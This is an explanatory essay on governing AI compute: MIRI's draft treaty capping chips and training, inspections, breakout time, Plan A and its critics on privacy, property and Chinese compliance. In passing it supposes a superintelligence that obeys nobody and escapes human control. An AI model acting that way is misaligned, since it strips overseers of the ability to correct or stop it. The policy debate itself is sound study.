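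*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives the same report's figures as 18 months to four years for development, then four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. MIRI hopes to shorten the second stage to one or two years by adding controls to existing chips, but inspectors could do this only if they already knew where the chips were.

There is little sign that development has sped up. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the secure second processor in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* said that on-chip counting of operations still had no working prototype. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that the US government hire Nvidia to build such controls and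 use the Defense Production Act to make the company give the work priority. The Chip Security Act, if Congress passes it, would create demand for location checks on exported chips, but these checks would not show what a chip is computing.

Until better controls exist, countries have to rely on inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips. Inspections could start without new technology, but each country would have to let foreign officials into some of its most commercially and militarily sensitive buildings.

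### How far arms control is a guide

Governments have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing large vehicles as they left and sometimes x-raying them. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends applying the agency's standard to AI chips, so that tampering is detectable rather than impossible.

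Similar methods could show that chips have stayed in a building, but chips are harder to supervise than missiles or fissile material. A missile's purpose is apparent from its shape, and sensors can detect the radiation from nuclear material. A chip looks the same whatever it is computing, and its owner can change its task through software without moving it, so inspectors watching the gates, as they did under the INF Treaty, would miss the change.

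MIRI's draft also includes challenge inspections, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, in which one country can demand access to a suspected site in another. The host government would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials would watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. A day is long enough to stop a training run and delete its files, but probably too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, so these inspections would enforce a hardware cap better than a training-compute threshold. But the draft requires its governing council to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

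Arms-control negotiators have sometimes limited a ban to what they could detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. An equivalent AI rule would cap only clusters large enough to find, perhaps those above 10,000 H100-equivalents. By MIRI's arithmetic, a cluster of that size could complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, and a cluster of 1,000 could do it in 12 days. Governments that adopted MIRI's training limit would therefore have to search for clusters much smaller than the ones they can confidently find.

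## Why do advocates of a ban want to control hardware, and what do their opponents answer?

MIRI's researchers know that governments may fail to find small clusters, and they still want hardware under control. Their case rests on four premises:

- A single violation of a ban could do irreversible harm.
- Nobody knows how much training compute is dangerous.
- Rival governments will not trust each other's declarations.
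- Of everything that goes into advanced AI, chips are the easiest to count and, if necessary, switch off.

Arms control can usually survive some failures. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which still restrains other countries. Scher and colleagues think a ban on superintelligence could not survive one such failure, and compare the danger of a single superintelligence to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Their draft therefore treats any unauthorised AI development above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, regardless of the violator's intentions.

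Because of the uncertainty about compute, advocates of a ban reject the compromise of continuing AI development for now and pausing when the danger becomes clear. A dangerous model might already exist by then.

No country can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. The two governments therefore need an agreement, but each would suspect the other of hiding chips, so voluntary registration would reassure neither.

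Advocates of a ban focus on chips because they are easier to control than the other things a developer needs. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to buy, house and supply with electricity. Training methods and data are information, so a thief can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant research skills, which is few enough to count. But a government can monitor those people only by intruding on their lives, and it cannot remove their knowledge.

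A commenter under the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A doubted that officials could slow improvements in AI techniques by more than a factor of two, but was much more confident in their ability to control chips and factories. In the commenter's invented example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly more capable. An overstretched American regulator takes months to raise the matter with the president, and by then European and American companies have copied the technique.

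### Which premises favour hardware

The danger of a single violation and the uncertainty about how much compute is safe are both reasons for a strict limit, but neither is a reason to limit hardware rather than training compute. A government convinced of both could set a very low training-compute threshold and punish violations with prison, without counting chips. The uncertainty also affects a hardware cap, because MIRI derived its 16-chip limit from a judgement about how much training is safe.

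Advocates of a ban want to control hardware in particular because rival countries distrust each other and chips can be counted. If China doubts an American declaration, it can't check the FLOP total of a training run it has never heard of, but it can look for buildings full of chips. A purely national ban would need a hardware cap less than a treaty between rivals would, because a government can search offices, compel testimony and prosecute offenders within its own country.

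The AI Futures Project also supports hardware control, but without a ban. Its Plan A would put chips under joint supervision and let AI advance. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written and would prefer a complete shutdown. But in comments collected in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, and thinks trying it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut down AI development.

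### Breakout time

Breakout time is the time a party would need to build a prohibited system after deciding to break an agreement. The term comes from nuclear policy. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. What matters to the other parties is how much of that time remains once they find out:

time to respond = breakout time − time before others notice

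Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerous model. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice as much as the largest training runs of 2025, 100,000 H100s would need about four months at the efficiency MIRI assumes. The table compares three starting points for a government that decides to cheat.

| Starting point | What the government must still do | When others could notice | Time to respond |
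|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s in a secret data centre | Train for four months | Possibly never | Possibly none |
| 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre | Expel the inspectors, then train for four months | When the inspectors leave | Nearly four months |
| No advanced chips and no chip industry | Rebuild the industry, then train | During the rebuilding | Probably years |

Supervision gives other governments more warning of a violation because they learn of it at the start, though it does not slow the training run. Gathering chips in known locations also makes them easier to disable, and Scher and colleagues expect that threat to deter some violations.

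Destroying the chips and their supply chain would lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, MIRI estimates. The same commenter on Plan A estimated 10 to 20 years if governments also destroyed the lithography machines and the equipment for making them, and dispersed the engineers.

One of Plan A's authors replied that dismantling the industry might be at least as good as their plan, but would make any hidden chips more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips gains little while its rivals have millions, but it might overtake them if they have given up advanced computing. The commenter answered that spies would probably discover such a project, and that its chips would wear out after about five years with no replacements available. Neither side had strong evidence. MIRI's draft leaves the chips in use to preserve the benefits of existing AI models and to balance effectiveness against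 political viability.

That choice carries a risk if the supervised stock grows. With a million H100s instead of 100,000, the run in the table would take 12 days, leaving other governments very little time to confirm a violation and agree on a response. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), from the AI research organisation Forethought, makes this objection to Plan A, under which the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's own estimate, each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven progress about five times as fast. A burst that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

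Plan A relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres if the other cheats. Forethought doubts that governments would detect cheating and act within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to act. If the United States cheated, China would have to decide whether to start an exchange that would destroy both countries' data centres, along with the factories and robots that could rebuild them. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought leans toward halting the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly, partly because adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy them.

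This problem affects MIRI's draft less, because its council can limit chip production, but the draft still depends on a prompt response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by one of its researchers, cites Yudkowsky's 2023 call in *TIME* magazine for a moratorium whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The essay points out that this assumes outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it before anyone builds a smarter-than-human system. A short breakout time makes that assumption less plausible, even if governments are willing to use force.

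### From a training ceiling to a hardware rule

Supporters of a ban once gave hardware less weight. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a ceiling on training. It prohibited AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the level MIRI later used, and called for regulating those above 10²¹ FLOP. Read literally, it also banned possessing and using systems above the ceiling, which would have included GPT-4, already on sale at the time.

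The draft treated hardware as a means of enforcement and did not cap how many chips anyone could hold. Governments would report the size and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware", a phrase the draft did not define, and would negotiate later about letting independent evaluators into their countries. A member could withdraw on six months' notice, which is longer than the four-month training run in the example above, but a member that cheated instead of withdrawing might give no warning.

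MIRI's draft keeps the earlier draft's training ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP but replaces self-reporting, which rivals had little reason to believe, with a numerical limit on unmonitored clusters, a deadline for moving larger ones, and inspectors. Scher and colleagues describe the FLOP thresholds as the limit on training and chip tracking as the way governments verify it. The hardware rule therefore supports the training ceiling rather than replacing it.

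### Why a disclosure law can tolerate gaps

Someone who wants developers to publish safety plans and report incidents can reasonably accept a training-compute threshold that misses some models. If a company trains a capable model just below California's threshold, the public loses a transparency report. The legislature can lower the threshold the next year, and the company can publish the missing information then.

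The same gap is much more serious under a ban whose supporters think one model could kill everyone. Suppose five prohibited training runs escape detection and each has an independent 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If the chance per run is one in 100,000, the total is about 0.005%. Someone who believes the higher figure therefore has much more reason to pay for worldwide inspections, instead of relying on reports, than someone who believes the lower one.

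Companies also have less reason to hide from a disclosure law than from a ban. OpenAI or Google can file a document and keep selling its model, but under a ban it would lose the model. Regulators enforcing a ban therefore have to detect people who are trying hard to hide. Hardware evidence is most useful for this, and self-reported training compute is least useful.

This explains why the EU and California could legislate without controlling chips, but it does not show that their laws would be adequate if MIRI were right about the danger. In that case, a report on a model above the threshold would do little good unless someone acted on it in time.

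### Privacy and lawful computing

Supporters of chip controls often compare them to controls on uranium. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a specialist who helped advise the US government on chip exports, rejects the comparison. In large quantities, uranium is used mainly for bombs and electricity, and governments can track it without watching anyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose, so the author argues that controlling them as tightly as some propose would intrude on everyone who uses them.

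The essay describes a months-long search for a technical solution that could pick out the dangerous uses and leave the rest private, and concludes that there probably isn't one. It still supports some export controls and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, arguing that milder controls carry less risk.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander compares chip regulation to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Manufacturers must register and accept inspections, and pharmacies need security against theft. Pharmacists record each sale in a database that doctors in the state can consult. The system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes contributes to shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and people who don't use or handle these medicines hardly notice the rules.

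Alexander distinguishes the direct cost of a rule from the cost of enforcing it. The ban on cocaine, for example, led to police raids, street searches and foreign drug cartels. He expects chip rules to be much easier to enforce because a few large companies own the factories. He estimates that the rules would make chips a few percent more expensive, while the price of a given amount of computing speed falls by about 30% a year. He expects the chip industry to move from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for burdensome regulation, though a chip expert he consulted put the starting point much lower.

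Alexander's comparison works well for making, selling and storing chips, but the essay's objection is mainly about how people use them. The medicine database is not a reassuring precedent on that point, because it records individual patients' purchases. How far chip inspections would affect users depends on what inspectors need to know. Measurements of power or network traffic might reveal a training run without exposing anyone's conversations with a chatbot. If running an existing model became dangerous, inspectors would need to know what people were asking it to do, and the privacy objection would be far stronger.

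Alexander defends only Plan A, and MIRI's draft would intrude more in some ways. It restricts what researchers may study and publish, and verification could include interviewing them. It also requires governments to find clusters of 17 chips, which have no distinctive outward signs, so finding them would be more like enforcing drug laws than inspecting a factory. But MIRI's draft exempts small holdings, and Plan A may not.

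American constitutional law is a further difficulty. The writer Ramez Naam, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says Plan A violates at least the spirit of the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourth, which restricts searches. His objection to speech limits would apply more strongly to MIRI's research restrictions. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, escape control and act against people. His disagreement with the plan's supporters is largely about how dangerous AI is, although agreeing on that would not determine what the courts would allow.

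### Who would hold the power

Whoever controls the world's chips would have great power even without reading anyone's messages. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* warns that a government could use this power to make its rule permanent, particularly when democracies are weakening. The paper argues that the resulting society could be worse than human extinction because it could contain vast suffering. It also argues that severe controls probably create more risk than they remove.

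Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse central data centres, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. They answer that uncontrolled development would concentrate power more. If a company built a superintelligence that followed instructions, between one and ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They add that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. To limit abuse, they suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

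This argument is meant for readers who doubt MIRI's main fear. MIRI expects a superintelligence built with current methods to obey nobody. If that happened, the company's leaders would have no more power than anyone else. The comparison also holds only if superintelligence would arrive without government action. If it is many decades away, or impossible, a chip regime would give governments new powers without preventing any concentration of power.

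Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes the dispute in much the same way. He would side with the critics if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A's position if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He says he does not know which to expect. He suggests that both sides agree now on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25%, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* welcomes the idea in principle but doubts that anyone would honour the agreement. MIRI has a further reason to reject it, because the first clear sign might come too late.

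Buterin also distinguishes between a system that lets any of several governments stop everyone's chips, which gives each of them a veto, and one that lets a government cut off its opponents and exempt itself, which concentrates power much more. Plan A aims for the first kind of system. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over its council's decisions, but smaller countries would have no comparable protection unless they joined the council.

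Plan A also tries to spread AI itself. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models, which concentrates power, but drop the requirement to publish research, which spreads it. MIRI's draft has no such balancing measure. It protects against a dominant company by barring all companies from building a much stronger model.

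### Property and compensation

Chip controls would also take some property rights away from people who bought their hardware legally. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok, another critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, argues that governments should not make large sacrifices of property rights without a very clear idea of the risk and the solution. He thinks wanting more time to find a solution does not meet that standard, and notes that companies already have a commercial reason to make their models controllable.

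MIRI's draft lets owners keep their chips under supervision, and the US Constitution would require the government to pay for any it took.

Compensation might not cover the main loss. A company that spent billions of dollars on a data centre to train new models could keep the building and the chips but lose the use that justified the investment. Whether the government would owe the company anything for restricting the use of its chips is a separate legal question from whether it must pay for chips it seizes. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

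A plan that leaves chips with their owners is easier to propose than one that destroys them, partly because destroying them would cost more. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million leading AI chips, and buying all of them at the 2025 price of an H100, about $31,000, would cost roughly $630 billion. The real figure could be quite different because the chips vary in price and age, and this estimate excludes lost business and the value of the factories.

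### Whether China would comply

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement and then cheat. They say American courts enforce treaties against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies could ignore the rules. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They also think China favours arms control because it is behind and hopes to slow the United States while it catches up.

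In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argues that a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie, so China would have a real interest in a deal. He agrees that neither government would trust the other, and says the deal must therefore work even if both try to cheat. Each country would send auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories. This system would not depend on Chinese courts, which answers much of the argument from Versailles. But it would not ensure that governments had the will to respond to violations, which the victors at Versailles lacked even though they knew about the violations.

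Dodge and Hochberg also consider AI almost impossible to verify. The same model can draft a legal document and a fraudulent email, and an inspector counting chips would see no difference. This is a good objection to a treaty about how people use models, but it is less effective against a limit on training, which leaves physical traces, or a limit on holdings, which requires inspectors only to find and count the hardware. Secret data centres remain the main weakness of both limits. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would advance slowly, but that estimate depends on how many chips governments fail to find.

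Dodge and Hochberg would instead have the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and skilled staff. Their own examples show how difficult this is. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to such chips through cloud services. But denial can still work despite these evasions, because each smuggled chip narrows the American lead only a little. A ban needs much better enforcement because it has to prevent every dangerous project.

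Denial also serves a different aim. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as quickly as possible, while MIRI's researchers think an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one. Even if denial worked perfectly, it would do little for readers who share MIRI's fear. Those who mainly fear Chinese power would lose a great deal from a treaty, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal.

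That loss could prevent a deal even if inspections worked. One commentator quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks China might accept equality in AI but would refuse a treaty that preserved American superiority. In the post's own view, an American government could not offer equality without getting a lot in return. Forethought worries that if Plan A collapsed and neither country destroyed the other's data centres, China would be in a much better position to win the race than it is today. By then it would have nearly caught up in computing power and would have access to published American methods.

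The history of arms control is inconclusive. Alexander considers the START treaties a partial success, since they limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades. He treats the Iran deal, which lasted barely two years for the United States, as a warning. He uses both to argue that an AI agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. MIRI's draft may have to last longer, so it depends more on several generations of American and Chinese leaders continuing to believe in the danger.

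Governments could test whether inspections work before deciding on a ban. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its existing talks with China on AI to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 appeal in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. A joint trial at a few data centres would show whether inspectors could detect training without learning commercial or military secrets, but not whether either country had hidden chips elsewhere.
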